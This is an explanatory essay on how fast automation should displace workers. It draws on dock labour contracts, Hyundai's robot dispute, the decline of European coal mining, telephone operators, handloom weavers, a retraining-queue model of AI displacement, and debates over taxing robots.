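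Employers may not install equipment that works without any human involvement, according to Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump*. For other new technology, they need the union's agreement, or an arbitrator's ruling if the two sides can't agree. This reverses the 1960 arrangement, which let employers use their own staffing numbers until an arbitrator decided.

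Employers may use semi-automated cranes but must add one job for each, including those already in use. This reduces job losses but doesn't prevent them. For example, ten ordinary cranes working two shifts might need 20 operators. If one person can run four semi-automated cranes by video, the port needs only five operators. The ten added jobs bring the total to 15, so five jobs disappear instead of 15. The new jobs may also require different skills. In New Jersey they will involve maintaining the cranes, which operators may need retraining to do.

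Clerical workers won stricter protection. The contract published by USMX (2026), the port employers' association, forbids employers to use automation, artificial intelligence or quantum computing for clerical work. Clerks must visually check every container that passes through a gate in real time. The union can ask for an outside audit of new technology, and a terminal that breaks the rules must pay $10,000 a day. That comes to $3.65 million a year, or the wages of 29 people each working 2,000 hours a year at $63 an hour. A terminal that could replace 100 people might be willing to pay the fine, but the union may also withhold labour from an employer that refuses to admit a violation.

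Dockworkers also gained a larger share of the container royalty, a payment per ton that the eastern union first negotiated in 1960. Employers used to keep half of the money above a certain tonnage but will now pay on the full amount. Labor Notes points out that the union takes 10% of these royalties in dues but only 0.9% of ordinary pay. The union therefore has its own financial reason to want busy ports, even if they employ fewer people.

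The contract rules out some machines until 2030, but it's harder to say how much the contract slows automation overall. The Port of Virginia plans to add 36 semi-automated cranes to the 116 it already has. Employers complain that American ports are falling behind automated ones such as Rotterdam. But the International Transport Forum, a research body linked to the OECD, concluded in 2021 that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones. If that is right, the ban on full automation costs customers less than employers suggest.

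### Hyundai's humanoid robots

In January 2026 Hyundai announced plans to use Atlas, a humanoid robot made by its subsidiary Boston Dynamics, in its factories, starting in 2028 at a plant in the US state of Georgia. The company's South Korean union objected immediately. In an internal letter quoted in Reuters' *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan* (2026), the union warned that "not a single robot" would enter the workplace without its agreement.

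Hyundai Motor's union had bargained over new technology before. Its 2023 deal included the introduction of "hypercasting", which makes large sections of a car body in one piece (The Asia Business Daily, *Hyundai Motor Company Reaches Uncontested Labor-Management Agreement*). This time it asked for guaranteed employment and working conditions "related to AI", along with bonuses equal to 30% of the previous year's net profit. In June more than 86% of its roughly 40,000 members voted to strike, according to *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment* (Lee, 2026).

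Hyundai denied that robots had caused the strikes that followed. In a statement to the news site Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Hyundai Claims Humanoid Robot Plan Is Not Part of Talks*, the company said the dispute was over pay and the retirement age, and that the talks did not cover the use of robots in Korean factories. The two accounts are compatible, because the company had no dated plan for robots in Korea and the union wanted guarantees before there was one. Some of the pay demands were also relevant to automation. The two sides were considering replacing overtime and night-shift payments with fixed wages, which would protect workers' incomes if robots reduced their hours.

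Hyundai Motor and its union reached a deal on 25 August after 60 hours of strikes. According to The Korea Times' *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (2026), both sides accepted that robotics was essential to the company's survival. Hyundai agreed to share information about new projects, and both sides promised to respond jointly to changes in the industry. The published terms do not include a veto over robots or a guarantee of employment. *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor* (Choi, 2026) lists a monthly raise of 100,000 won (about $72), large bonuses and a later retirement age if the law changes.

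Hyundai also promised to hire 500 production workers by the end of 2028. If members typically work for about 30 years, more than 1,000 of the 40,000 probably retire each year, so the workforce could still shrink considerably without any dismissals. A later retirement age would slow the decline.

The union has no members in Georgia, so its threat to keep robots out has little force there. *Hyundai Motor Group opens robot training center in US* (Lee, 2026) reports that Hyundai's training centre for the robots in Georgia was fully operational in September and that Hyundai planned to use about 25,000 of them worldwide over the next few years. Korean workers may therefore later have to negotiate with a company that already knows how to run factories with robots and could move production to those factories.

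### People outside the deal

Applicants gain least from these agreements. The 1960 dock fund covered only "present fully registered" workers, so casual workers and future recruits had no claim to it. By 1977 Pacific ports needed about half as many hours of work as in 1960, and the remaining jobs were better paid and harder to get. Newcomers, as in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, can still choose another trade, which is a reason to protect them less. But in a port town with few other well-paid jobs for people without degrees, young people may lose a great deal.

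Customers do not always pay for such deals. On the Pacific docks, labour costs per ton fell by a third between 1960 and 1977, or by about two-thirds after inflation, even with the higher wages and the payments to the fund. Competition between shipping lines probably passed some of this saving on to importers and exporters. Railway customers got no comparable benefit from paying for unneeded firemen. Customers can also lose heavily during negotiations. The National Association of Manufacturers' *Dockworkers Ratify Labor Contract* puts the cost of the 2024 port strike at up to $2 billion, although its members had an interest in stressing the damage. Hyundai's strikes cost it about 55,200 vehicles and more than 2.3 trillion won in sales, but it may recover some of those losses by raising production later.

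Rivals outside the agreement are often a bigger problem. Small coal mines that did not pay the 40-cent levy could undercut those that did. One small company accused the union and the large mines of using high wages and the levy to drive it out of business. In 1965 the Supreme Court ruled in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* that a union could lose its exemption from competition law if it conspired with some employers to impose wages on others. A union that wants to share in the gains from machines must therefore be careful how it stops outside firms from undercutting the deal.

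Foreign competitors are harder still to include in an agreement on pace. In 1959 nearly 500,000 American steelworkers went on strike when companies tried to remove a clause that limited cuts in crew sizes and working hours. The workers kept the clause, but customers found foreign suppliers during the strike, and that year the United States imported more steel than it exported for the first time in the twentieth century. Ports are better protected from foreign competition, because a ship with goods for New York can't unload them in Rotterdam. Hyundai faces growing competition from Chinese carmakers, and its operating profit fell by 30.8% in the first quarter of 2026, largely because of American tariffs.

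Most workers have no union to bargain over the pace of automation for them. Only about 6% of private-sector employees in the United States belong to one, and few of those can stop an industry as dockworkers can. Proposed legal limits on AI at work would cover more people, but legislators would have to set one rule for workplaces where unions and employers could have agreed on different ones.

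## Were workers better off when their trade declined slowly?

A slow decline gives people time to find other work or reach retirement, but it also gives employers time to recruit newcomers into a trade with no future. Coal miners, telephone operators and handloom weavers lost their trades at very different speeds, and the slowest of these declines was among the harshest for workers.

### Coal in Germany, Britain and the Netherlands

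Western Europe's coal mines closed mainly because other fuels became cheaper. *German Just Transition* (Furnaro, Herpich and colleagues, 2021) traces the German crisis to cheap foreign coal and oil, and *Lessons from Germany's hard coal mining phase-out* (Oei, Brauers and Herpich, 2020) also finds that the causes were mostly economic. Mines did mechanise as they shrank, but pits without customers would have closed anyway. Coal is therefore useful evidence about the pace of job losses, but not about mechanisation itself.

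The Ruhr figures below come from a 2019 presentation by the energy economist Oei. The British figures come from *Job displacement costs of phasing out coal* (Rud, Simmons and colleagues, 2022).

| | Mining jobs at the start | Jobs lost per year | Yearly loss as a share of starting jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruhr, 1957–67 | 500,000 | 27,000 | 5.4% |
| Ruhr, 1967–77 | 230,000 | 8,000 | 3.5% |
| Ruhr, 1977–2017 | 150,000 | 3,600 | 2.4% |
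| Britain, 1980–94 | about 230,000 | over 14,000 | about 6% |
| Netherlands, 1965–74 | about 45,000 | 5,000 | 11% |

More than half of the Ruhr's mining jobs disappeared in the first ten years of its decline, even though the region is the usual example of a slow one. That was close to Britain's average pace, although Britain's decline sped up in 1985 and 1986, when a third of its mines closed.

The Ruhr's first decade of closures caused little unemployment because West Germany was booming, with national unemployment around 1% for most of the 1960s. Many miners left for better jobs before their pits closed, and the mines recruited men from Turkey and South Korea to replace them. Britain had a similar experience. It lost roughly 400,000 mining jobs between the late 1950s and the early 1970s, about twice as many as after 1980, but the earlier losses caused much less hardship.

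German policy mattered more once the boom ended. In the late 1960s the government got the owners of most Ruhr mines to merge them into one company, Ruhrkohle, which could move miners from closing pits to open ones. From the early 1970s older miners could claim an allowance until their pensions began. In 2007 the federal and state governments, the company and the union agreed to end coal subsidies by 2018, which gave the remaining 33,000 or so workers eleven years' notice.

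Furnaro and colleagues write that none of the miners who left in the 1960s went straight into unemployment, because they all retired early or moved to another job. That is hard to believe of every one of several hundred thousand people, and it leaves open how much they earned afterwards. Still, the contrast with Britain is large.

British mines also depended on subsidies, which the government began to withdraw in 1985 after defeating a year-long strike. The number of working mines fell from more than 200 at the start of the 1980s to 26 by 1994. Rud and colleagues used a national earnings survey to follow 2,152 people who left mining for good between 1979 and 1995. They compared each miner with a manual manufacturing worker of similar age, pay and location.

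| Years after leaving the mine | Weekly pay of those with a job | Share in work | Earnings, counting people without a job as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −42% | −75 points | −92% |
| 5 | −35% | −39 points | −58% |
| 10 | −37% | −25 points | −44% |
| 15 | −22% | −19 points | −28% |

Over fifteen years, the miners lost about four to six years' worth of their old earnings. American research on mass layoffs, which Rud and colleagues use for comparison, found a loss of 1.7 years' earnings over two decades. For the higher British figure, Rud and colleagues count anyone who disappears from the payroll records as earning nothing, including people who became self-employed, and they leave out redundancy pay. After the strike, that pay came to about £1,000 for each year of service. A miner with twenty years' service would have received roughly £36,000 in 2000 prices, against lost earnings of up to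 £100,000.

It is unclear how much of these losses came from the speed of the closures, because Rud and colleagues did not compare miners from fast and slow closures. The British miners also lost their jobs when work was scarce, with national unemployment above 10% for much of the 1980s. But speed probably made the losses worse in pit villages, where hundreds of men with the same skills began looking for work at once.

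Many British miners who lost their jobs never found other work. Rud and colleagues cite a study of men who had been miners in 1981. Ten years later, only about 30% had jobs, and around half were permanently sick or had retired early. Britain thus ended up with an unplanned form of early retirement, paid for partly through sickness benefits and less generous than Germany's.

The Dutch government closed its coal mines faster than Germany did but planned the closures in advance. The Netherlands had discovered a huge gas field at Groningen in 1959, and in December 1965 the economics minister, Joop den Uyl, announced that coal mining in the province of Limburg would end. The last mine closed nine years later. The government promised replacement jobs, subsidised a car factory and moved part of the national statistics office to the mining district. The state mining company received a share of the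 gas business and became the chemicals firm DSM.

This worked reasonably well while the economy was growing. But the pits closed faster than new jobs appeared, and the last of them shut just after the 1973 oil crisis. Unemployment in the district then rose well above the national average, and many former miners lived on disability benefits. Nine years' notice was enough time to organise the closures, but not to build a new local economy before the recession.

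### What the slow decline cost, and what it did for the Ruhr

Germany spent at least €330 billion on direct and indirect subsidies for hard coal, according to Oei (2020). That is about €550,000 for each of the 600,000 jobs the industry had at its peak. Taxpayers paid most of it, and until 1995 households and firms also paid a surcharge on their electricity bills.

A rough calculation suggests that the subsidies were an expensive way to protect miners. The largest British loss, £100,000 in 2000 prices, was worth about €160,000. Paying that much to each of the 600,000 German workers would have cost around €100 billion, well under half of the subsidies even after allowing for later inflation. The subsidies also bought other things, such as a domestic fuel supply and business for local shops and suppliers, and cash payments wouldn't have given anybody a job. But most of the money kept mines producing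 coal that was cheaper to import, and only some of it helped people leave mining.

The subsidies may even have delayed the region's recovery for a long time. Furnaro and colleagues conclude that early policies to preserve the old industries prevented change and left public budgets in debt. Mining companies also owned much of the Ruhr's land and were reluctant to sell it to new employers who might compete for their workers. In 1980 the state began buying derelict industrial sites so that other firms could use them. *Germany*, a World Resources Institute case study of the Ruhr, reports that opposition to closing the mines raised the cost of the transition, and that support grew from the 1990s as the government gave local people and unions a larger role.

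The Ruhr is still poorer than much of western Germany, and Gelsenkirchen, once a major mining city, regularly has one of the country's highest unemployment rates. The region also lost most of its steel jobs, so the decline of coal mining explains only part of this. Former British coalfields remain among the poorest places in the United Kingdom, despite retraining schemes and public investment. Researchers at Sheffield Hallam University estimated in 2007 that new jobs for men had replaced about 60% of the coal jobs lost since 1981. The slower decline in Germany helped miners more than it helped the towns where their children would look for work.

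Germany is closing its coal-fired power stations and lignite mines under a law that sets 2038 as the final date. *Earnings lost in the green transition* (Triantafyllou, 2026) finds that the law has reduced affected workers' yearly earnings by 8.6% and their days in work by 5.4%. Almost all of the loss fell on people in electricity generation rather than mining. These averages cover everyone in the exposed industries and districts, so they are not comparable with the British figures for people who had already left the mines. But they show that setting a closure date many years ahead can hurt workers well before that date.

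### Telephone operators

American telephone operators experienced both a slow decline and a sudden one. They connected calls by plugging wires into a switchboard, and in 1920 about 2% of working women in the United States did this job. AT&T, which ran most of the network, began replacing operators in 1919 with mechanical switches that let callers dial numbers themselves. About 32% of its telephones had dial service by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but the last exchange did not switch until 1978.

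Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, explain that AT&T automated slowly because call switching affected nearly every other part of its business and was therefore hard to change. The delay was not a policy to pace automation. Within a town, the changeover took only a few minutes, after engineers had spent two or three years preparing. They cut the wires to the old switchboard and connected the new machine.

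In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these local dates to measure what happened to women's work. They searched company archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages to find when each city switched. Their main sample has 2,845 cities of up to 100,000 people, of which 261 had switched by the 1940 census. Larger cities tended to switch first, so they allowed for different trends in cities of different sizes. Some of the remaining differences in timing were close to accidental. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not switch until 1939.

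Women often changed their names at marriage, so Feigenbaum and Gross followed individual women using family trees that genealogists had linked to census records. They found about 27,000 operators in records from ten years later and compared most of them with working women of similar age and family background from the same neighbourhood.

Women over 25 lost the most. In cities that had switched, they were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job ten years later than they would otherwise have been. The effect on younger operators was smaller and less certain. Across all ages, operators who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved into a lower-paid kind of job, and their occupations typically paid 5% to 6% less. In a government survey of 78 displaced operators in two cities, the telephone company had rehired 18 after a year, other employers had hired 33,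 and the remaining 27 had been hired by neither.

Ordinary turnover may have spared many others from layoffs. According to AT&T's records, up to 40% of operators left each year. At that rate, if a company stopped hiring permanent staff when it began preparing for dial service, 64% of its operators would have left after two years and 78% after three. AT&T expected mechanical switching to eliminate up to 80% of operator jobs in large cities, so attrition over three years could have made nearly all of the cuts. But young women accounted for much of the turnover. The women who stayed were often older and had made a career of the job, so a two-year delay would have helped them much less than the average turnover rate suggests.

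Among young women who reached working age after the switch, the share in work did not measurably change, even though the number of operators aged 16 to 25 fell by 50% to 80%. Among those who worked, the share employed as operators fell by 1.5 percentage points, while the share working as typists and secretaries rose by 0.5 points and the share in restaurants by 0.8. Women in their early twenties more often went into office work, while teenagers more often became waitresses, which usually paid less.

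The estimate for overall employment is imprecise. The lost operator jobs were equal to about 0.7% of all young women, including those who didn't work. The 95% confidence range for employment runs from a fall of 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.9, so the data cannot quite rule out that every lost job reduced employment by one. The wage estimate is even less precise, since changes of 10% in either direction would fit the evidence. But most of the growth in secretarial work came in local industries that had not employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers found new uses for women who would otherwise have worked for the telephone company.

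This adjustment depended on the local economy. Young women's employment did fall after the switch in cities where the Great Depression was most severe. Cities with a lot of manufacturing also adjusted less well, probably because factories there mostly hired men.

The sudden switch to dial telephones in a town had an advantage for school-leavers, who could then see that operating a switchboard had little future. A slower change within each town would have given older operators more time, but it might also have attracted more young women into the job.

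### Handloom weavers

English cotton weavers had decades to leave a declining trade, and for much of that time more people joined it. In *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom* (2018), Robert Allen treats their history as a case of creative destruction, in which a new way of producing ruins an old one. Factory spinning made yarn cheap in the late eighteenth century and created plenty of well-paid work for people who wove it at home, but factory weaving then took that work away.

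The statistician George Henry Wood estimated in 1910 that the number of cotton handloom weavers rose from about 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, while their typical earnings fell from about 20 shillings a week to 8. In 1830 there were still about 240,000 weavers, earning around 6 shillings. Historians still use these estimates. They are rough, because nobody counted weavers reliably at the time, but pay clearly fell sharply while the number of weavers did not fall. Food became cheaper after the Napoleonic Wars, though not nearly enough to make up for the fall in pay.

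In 1813 Britain still had far too few power looms to threaten 200,000 weavers. The first part of the fall came instead from wartime disruption to trade, which hurt sales, and from overcrowding among weavers. Plain cotton weaving took only weeks to learn, a loom was cheap, and children could help at home. Irish migrants and discharged soldiers also took up weaving. When the price for each piece of cloth fell, families often put another child to work at a loom to keep up their income, which increased the supply of cloth and pushed the price down further.

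By the late 1820s power looms were common enough to keep hand weavers' pay low. Hand weavers didn't all leave the trade at once because, as in Lehr and Restrepo's model, their pay fell along with the cost of weaving by machine. If a power loom can weave a piece of cloth for 2 shillings, a hand weaver who makes four pieces a week can earn no more than 8 shillings. If a better loom cuts the cost to 1 shilling and 6 pence, the weaver can keep working for 6 shillings a week. The mill owner would save almost nothing by replacing a weaver who accepts that wage, so the weaver stays employed but earns less.

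*The Industrial Revolution*, an older economic history, reports that hand weavers of cheap cloth earned so little that employers saved almost nothing by using machines. Their low pay slowed adoption as an automation tax would, but the weavers bore the whole cost. Some weavers of better cloth were safer from machines because fashions changed quickly and customers ordered small amounts.

Newcomers greatly increased the number of people who suffered. If 3% of weavers died, retired or left each year in the 1820s, about 7,000 people a year must have joined to keep the total at 240,000. That would be roughly 70,000 new weavers in ten years, all of whom started after pay had collapsed.

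An invented example shows how much it matters whether new people keep joining a declining trade. A trade has 100,000 workers, and 5,000 leave every year. If nobody replaces them, the trade is empty after twenty years without any dismissals. If 4,000 people join each year, 80,000 workers remain after twenty years, and 180,000 people have depended on the trade instead of 100,000. A sudden collapse would be worse for the original workers but would spare most of the 80,000 who joined later.

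Weavers had reasons not to leave the trade. Many lived in villages with little other work, and cotton mills preferred to hire women and teenagers, who were cheaper than grown men. Parliament rejected bills to protect weavers' pay in 1808 and 1835. A royal commission that reported in 1841 also opposed a minimum rate and thought weavers should keep their children out of the trade. By then the number of cotton handloom weavers was falling quickly, and only about 43,000 remained in 1850.

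A tax on power looms in 1815 might have raised weavers' pay for a while. But anyone could enter the trade, so better pay would also have attracted more weavers. Guerreiro and colleagues designed their temporary robot tax to avoid the same danger. Limiting entry would have been difficult because people could learn to weave at home, and it would have shut out poor migrants who had few better options.

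### When extra time helped

Closing a trade to new workers works best when many of its current workers are near retirement. Suppose a workforce is spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 60, everyone retires at 60, and nobody leaves early. If the employer stops hiring, a quarter of the workers will have retired after ten years and half after twenty. If people can retire at 50 instead, half will have gone after ten years and three-quarters after twenty. Retiring people ten years earlier can replace a decade of delay, but somebody has to support each retiree for ten more years, and the economy loses the work they could have done elsewhere. The British miners in Rud and colleagues' sample were 41 on average, so even retirement at 50 would have left most of them needing another job.

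Workers who leave a declining trade need other jobs nearby. The Ruhr got through its fastest decade of closures because other employers were short of workers, while the Dutch plan ran into trouble when the economy slowed. Telephone operators usually lived in towns with shops and offices, which pit and weaving villages lacked. Where work is scarce, extra time helps only if it is long enough for new employers to arrive or for families to move away.

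Money matters too, especially if it comes from outside the declining industry. German miners could rely on taxpayers even as coal sales fell, whereas American miners lost benefits when the levy on coal brought in less. Unlike a subsidy for each ton of coal, an allowance or a retraining grant goes to the worker and can continue after the mine has closed.

These cases can't show how much each condition mattered, because the conditions tended to occur together. The Ruhr had a boom, a large public budget and a strong union, while the weavers had none of these. But the Ruhr and British coal in the 1960s suggest that the state of the job market can matter more than the speed of closure. If so, a fixed timetable is a poor way to protect workers. A government would do better to let jobs go quickly while vacancies are plentiful and slow down in a recession. However, employers would find it harder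 to plan, and every recession would bring demands for another delay.

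## How much total gain does a slower pace give up?

### The arithmetic of delay

A government that delays a machine also delays whatever the machine would add to output. Suppose a technology will permanently raise the level of a country's output by 7% without changing its yearly growth rate. If the gain arrives five years late, the country goes without 7% of its output in each of those years, or 35% of one year's output in total. If later income is counted for less than present income, at a discount rate of 4% a year, the loss is about 32%. A household with an income of $50,000 and a proportional share of the gain would lose $17,500 before discounting.

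Most pacing policies spread adoption over more years rather than postponing all of it, so the loss depends on the average delay. In the earlier example of an occupation that disappears over either five or fifteen years, jobs disappear five years later on average on the slow path. If a 7% gain arrived in step with those job losses, the slow path would also give up 35% of a year's output.

The loss can be much larger if the delay also lowers yearly growth. Suppose growth falls from 2% to 1.9%. Output will be permanently about 0.5% lower than it would have been if growth recovers after five years, and the gap will keep widening if growth never recovers.

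| Total loss so far, as a share of one year's output | After 10 years | After 25 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% gain arrives five years late | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| Growth is 0.1 points lower for five years | 4% | 11% | 24% |
| Growth is 0.1 points lower permanently | 5% | 31% | 125% |

Any loss from slower growth comes on top of the 35%. The loss from a permanent slowdown too small for most people to notice would become the larger of the two after about 26 years.

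### A queue for retraining

These sums leave out the losses that a slower pace avoids. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) calculates how large a productivity gain must be to justify getting it sooner when displaced workers compete for limited help in finding new work. In the model, AI eventually replaces 35% of human work at either pace, and firms start with a tenth of that change already made. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level on the slower path and 4.4 years on the faster one. In the worst year, about 2.6% of the workforce loses its work on the slower path and almost 9% on the faster one.

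Displaced workers need instructors, course places, certificates and advice, and a country can't expand these overnight. The number of people who complete the move to new work each year is

*M* = *Z*(1 − e^(−*ρU*/*Z*))

*U* is the number of displaced workers still retraining or looking for work, and *Z* is the most people the system can handle in a year. *ρ* is the rate at which people finish when there is no crowding. Levy Yeyati sets it at 1.26 a year, based on American training records, so without crowding people take about nine and a half months on average to finish.

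When the queue is short, *M* is close to *ρU*, so each person finishes at a rate of about *ρ*. As the queue grows, *M* approaches *Z* but cannot exceed it, so each new arrival makes the others wait longer. In the main scenario, *Z* is 2.6% of the workforce. With 100,000 workers and 1,000 people in the queue, about 1,000 would finish each year, and the average wait would be a year. With 10,000 in the queue, only about 2,600 would finish each year, and the wait would be nearly four years.

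Some people give up and leave the labour force, for instance by claiming disability benefits or retiring early. When jobs disappear faster, leaving becomes more attractive because the wait for new work is longer. Faster job losses also mean that many retrained workers enter the same kinds of jobs at once, which lowers the pay they can expect.

Levy Yeyati adjusted the model so that 8% of displaced workers leave the workforce for good on the slower path, to match a 2024 survey of displaced Americans. The model then predicts that 26% leave on the faster path. AI displaces 31.5% of the workforce from the start of the comparison on either path, so these shares amount to 2.5% and 8.2% of all workers. The 26% depends on how strongly people react to a longer wait. Levy Yeyati based that reaction on research finding that longer unemployment benefits made people slightly less likely to stop looking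 for work.

The average productivity gain arrives about six years earlier on the faster path. The total gain would have to be 12.0% of output to make up for the additional lost work. About 8 points of this come from people who leave for good, and about 4 from time spent in the queue.

The required gain is lower, 7.2%, if free time has value. In an experiment with American job applicants, Alexandre Mas and Amanda Pallais found that people valued time out of work at 58% of what a job would pay. Levy Yeyati therefore counts only 42% of the earnings lost by people who leave the labour force, which reduces the part of the required gain that offsets those losses from about 8 percentage points to 3.4. He still counts time spent in the queue as a complete loss.

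Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of AI's productivity gains. One is 1.4%, based on the hours workers say they save. The other two are from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and are about 4% and 9% over ten years. Only the 9% estimate meets the welfare threshold, and none meets the output threshold. But the OECD published its figures in 2024, and AI has since become far more capable.

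A rough calculation shows how much AI would have to save to reach each threshold. In the model, wages make up 60% of output, so the work that AI has yet to take over costs about 19% of output. AI would have to do that work for 38% less than people do to raise output by 7.2%, and for 63% less to raise it by 12.0%. The industrial robots on which Lehr and Restrepo based their model saved about 26%, so the slower path would be better for a technology like that. Software that did the work for a tenth of the wage would save 90%, more than enough to pass both thresholds.

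An employer has no reason to consider how a layoff affects other people in the queue. Levy Yeyati estimates that displacing one more person at the peak of the slower path costs society 2.5 years of average earnings. About half of that is the worker's own loss, and the remaining 1.29 years fall on others in the queue. If the person were displaced five years later, the cost to others would be only 0.46 years. This externality gives a government a reason to discourage layoffs when the queue is longest, even if it doesn't want less automation in the end.

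### When retraining is very scarce

In the model, slowing automation helps more the less capacity a country has for retraining, but only up to a point.

| Most people who can move to new work each year, as a share of the workforce | Gain needed to justify the faster path: welfare | Gain needed: market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
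| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

When capacity is very low, many displaced workers leave for good even on the slower path. At a capacity of 1.31% a year, 24% leave on the slower path and 45% on the faster one. At 0.44%, finding new work for everybody AI displaces would take about 72 years, so spreading the job losses over fifteen years instead of four makes less difference. A much slower path might still help, but Levy Yeyati does not test one. The case for slowing weakens only a little, since the threshold at the lowest capacity is still above the main scenario's 7.2%.

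Expanding retraining reduces the need to slow automation. Doubling capacity from the main scenario lowers the welfare threshold from 7.2% to 3.4% without delaying the technology. But doubling it could be a huge task. In the United States, 2.6% of the workforce is more than four million people a year, while the main federal training programme trained 37,119 displaced workers in its 2024 programme year. However, most people who change jobs never use that programme.

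Levy Yeyati makes several simplifications that affect the results:

- Nobody has measured retraining capacity, so the figures for it are scenarios, and the shape of the queue equation is an assumption.
- Workers don't get closer to retirement while they wait, which can exaggerate the earnings lost by people who leave after a long time in the queue.
- A dollar is worth the same to everyone. This leaves out the hardship of displaced workers who can't borrow, which is Beraja and Zorzi's main reason for slowing automation.
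- The productivity gain is the same at either pace, so firms lose no learning by adopting slowly.
- The survey behind the 8% figure questioned people only once, so it can't show how many had left the labour force permanently.
- The slower pace is free. A real tax or ban would have costs of its own.

The results also depend on how much work AI eventually takes over. The welfare threshold falls to 3.8% if AI takes over 25% of work instead of 35%, and rises to 9.9% if AI takes over 45%. Valuing free time at 30% of pay instead of 58% raises the threshold to 9.5%.

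### The tomato harvester

The mechanical tomato harvester is a rare case in which economists weighed a machine's benefits against the wages workers lost. Researchers at the University of California developed the machine and a tougher tomato that it could pick without crushing. The Henry Ford museum's article *Contradictory Impacts* reports that machines picked about half a percent of California's crop in 1961, 20% in 1965, 70% in 1966 and 99.9% in 1970. Early machines cut the harvest labour for each ton by 60%, according to a 2012 article in the farm economics magazine *Choices*. If the crop had stayed the same size, harvest work would have fallen by about a third between 1965 and 1966.

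Schmitz and Seckler (1970), in *Mechanized Agriculture and Social Welfare*, estimated that society's return on the research and development was around 1,000% before counting workers' losses. Even with a return that high, the pickers could have lost more than the winners gained if the research cost far less than the pickers earned. Schmitz and Seckler therefore also subtracted the lost wages, and still found a highly favourable return. The gains could have covered compensation for the pickers, but they had no union to demand it and received none. In the same decade, Pacific coast dockworkers received millions of dollars a year for accepting new methods that they had the power to block.

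Charlton, Taylor and colleagues (2019) add in *Innovations for a Shrinking Agricultural Workforce* that in most cases nobody even identified who had lost out. Opponents sued the university in 1979 for spending public money on a machine that they said put people out of work and benefited only large growers. By then machines had been picking almost the whole crop for about ten years.

Most of the gain from mechanical tomato harvesting went to consumers. *Economic Impacts on Consumers, Growers, and Processors Resulting from Mechanical Tomato Harvesting* (Kim, Schaible and colleagues, 1987) estimates that consumers gained between $297 million and $733 million from 1960 to 1977, while growers and processors each gained between $70 million and $197 million. These estimates leave out workers' losses. If the lowest total, $437 million, was spread evenly over the twelve years from 1966, a five-year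 delay would have cost about $180 million, two-thirds of it to consumers.

It is less clear whether a delay would have helped the pickers. The area planted with tomatoes for processing more than doubled between 1960 and 1977, which created work in fields and canneries. A University of California engineer later argued that this work more than replaced the lost harvest jobs, although the university had an interest in that conclusion. The new jobs appeared over many years, while much of the old work disappeared in one or two seasons, and the new jobs did not necessarily go to the same people. Slower adoption might have let more pickers move into them.

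But growers were already short of workers. In 1964 the United States ended the programme that had brought many farm workers from Mexico, so the machines partly replaced people who were no longer allowed to come. Without the machines, growers might have planted fewer tomatoes or paid the remaining pickers more.

### Enlarging output and sharing it

If a machine produces enough to compensate everyone it harms, a government could let firms use it immediately and share the proceeds. Lawrence Summers, a former United States Treasury secretary, made this argument in 2017 against Bill Gates's proposal to tax robots. Gates renewed the proposal in August 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The main example in *Robots are wealth creators and taxing them is illogical* (Summers, 2017) is a group of 50 people who can build robots that do the work of 100. A high enough tax would stop them from building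 the robots. Summers would rather have the extra output and use taxes and benefits to protect displaced workers.

Suppose 100 people produce 100 units of output, and robots then allow 50 of them to produce the same amount. If the other 50 are as productive in new jobs as they were before, total output rises to 150. If they are half as productive, it rises to 125. In that case, the government could restore the displaced workers' incomes by taking 25 units from the people who gained, who would still be 25 units better off. But if the displaced workers never find other work, output stays at 100 and the only gain is free time. Summers's argument is therefore strongest when people can change jobs quickly, which a fast wave of automation can make harder.

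Summers also doubts that officials could decide which machines to tax. Boarding-pass kiosks and word processors save labour, and vaccines eliminate jobs in medicine by preventing disease. Some of these technologies improve the product as well, so taxing them would hurt customers by more than the lost labour savings.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) gives some support to sharing the gains from AI instead of slowing its adoption. In its model, a monopoly supplier raises the price of AI, so other firms adopt it more slowly. Wage gaps widen less than they would under competition, but total output is lower, which leaves less to share. With competition, a government can tax the people whose skills AI makes more valuable, such as machine learning engineers, and pay displaced workers enough to leave all workers better off. The tax rate needed to maintain displaced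 workers' old standard of living rises at first but later falls because the incomes being taxed grow.

Jackson and Kanik assume, however, that people work just as much when taxes on their wages rise, and that displaced workers move straight into other tasks at lower pay, without a period of unemployment. These assumptions remove the main practical difficulties of compensation.

### Lost learning and production abroad

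Slower adoption can also make technology improve more slowly, because manufacturers and users learn from experience. In many industries, the cost of a product falls by a roughly constant percentage each time the total number ever made doubles. Suppose robot makers have sold 10,000 robots, sell 5,000 a year, and cut their costs by 20% with each doubling. Their total sales will double in two years. If a pacing policy halves their annual sales, doubling will take four years, and buyers will pay more in the meantime.

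Summers points out that innovators capture only a small part of the benefit of their innovations, because competitors copy them. For example, a new method might cost a firm $1 million and be worth $1.5 million to its industry but only $800,000 to the firm itself. The firm would not invest, even though the industry would gain. This externality works in the opposite direction from the crowded retraining queue, and it is a reason to subsidise some technologies rather than tax them. The argument applies best to firms that try something new, because a firm that buys a standard machine after thousands of others teaches its competitors little.

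Summers also warns, as Ricardo did two centuries earlier, that production will move to countries that do not slow down. If enough of it moves, slowing down eliminates more jobs than it saves. For example, a machine might eliminate 40 of a factory's 100 jobs. If the government bans the machine and foreign competitors take 20% of the factory's sales, about 20 people lose their jobs, so the ban saves 20 jobs. If competitors take 60%, about 60 people lose their jobs, 20 more than with the machine. Customers usually switch suppliers gradually, so a short delay is much safer for the workers than a long one.

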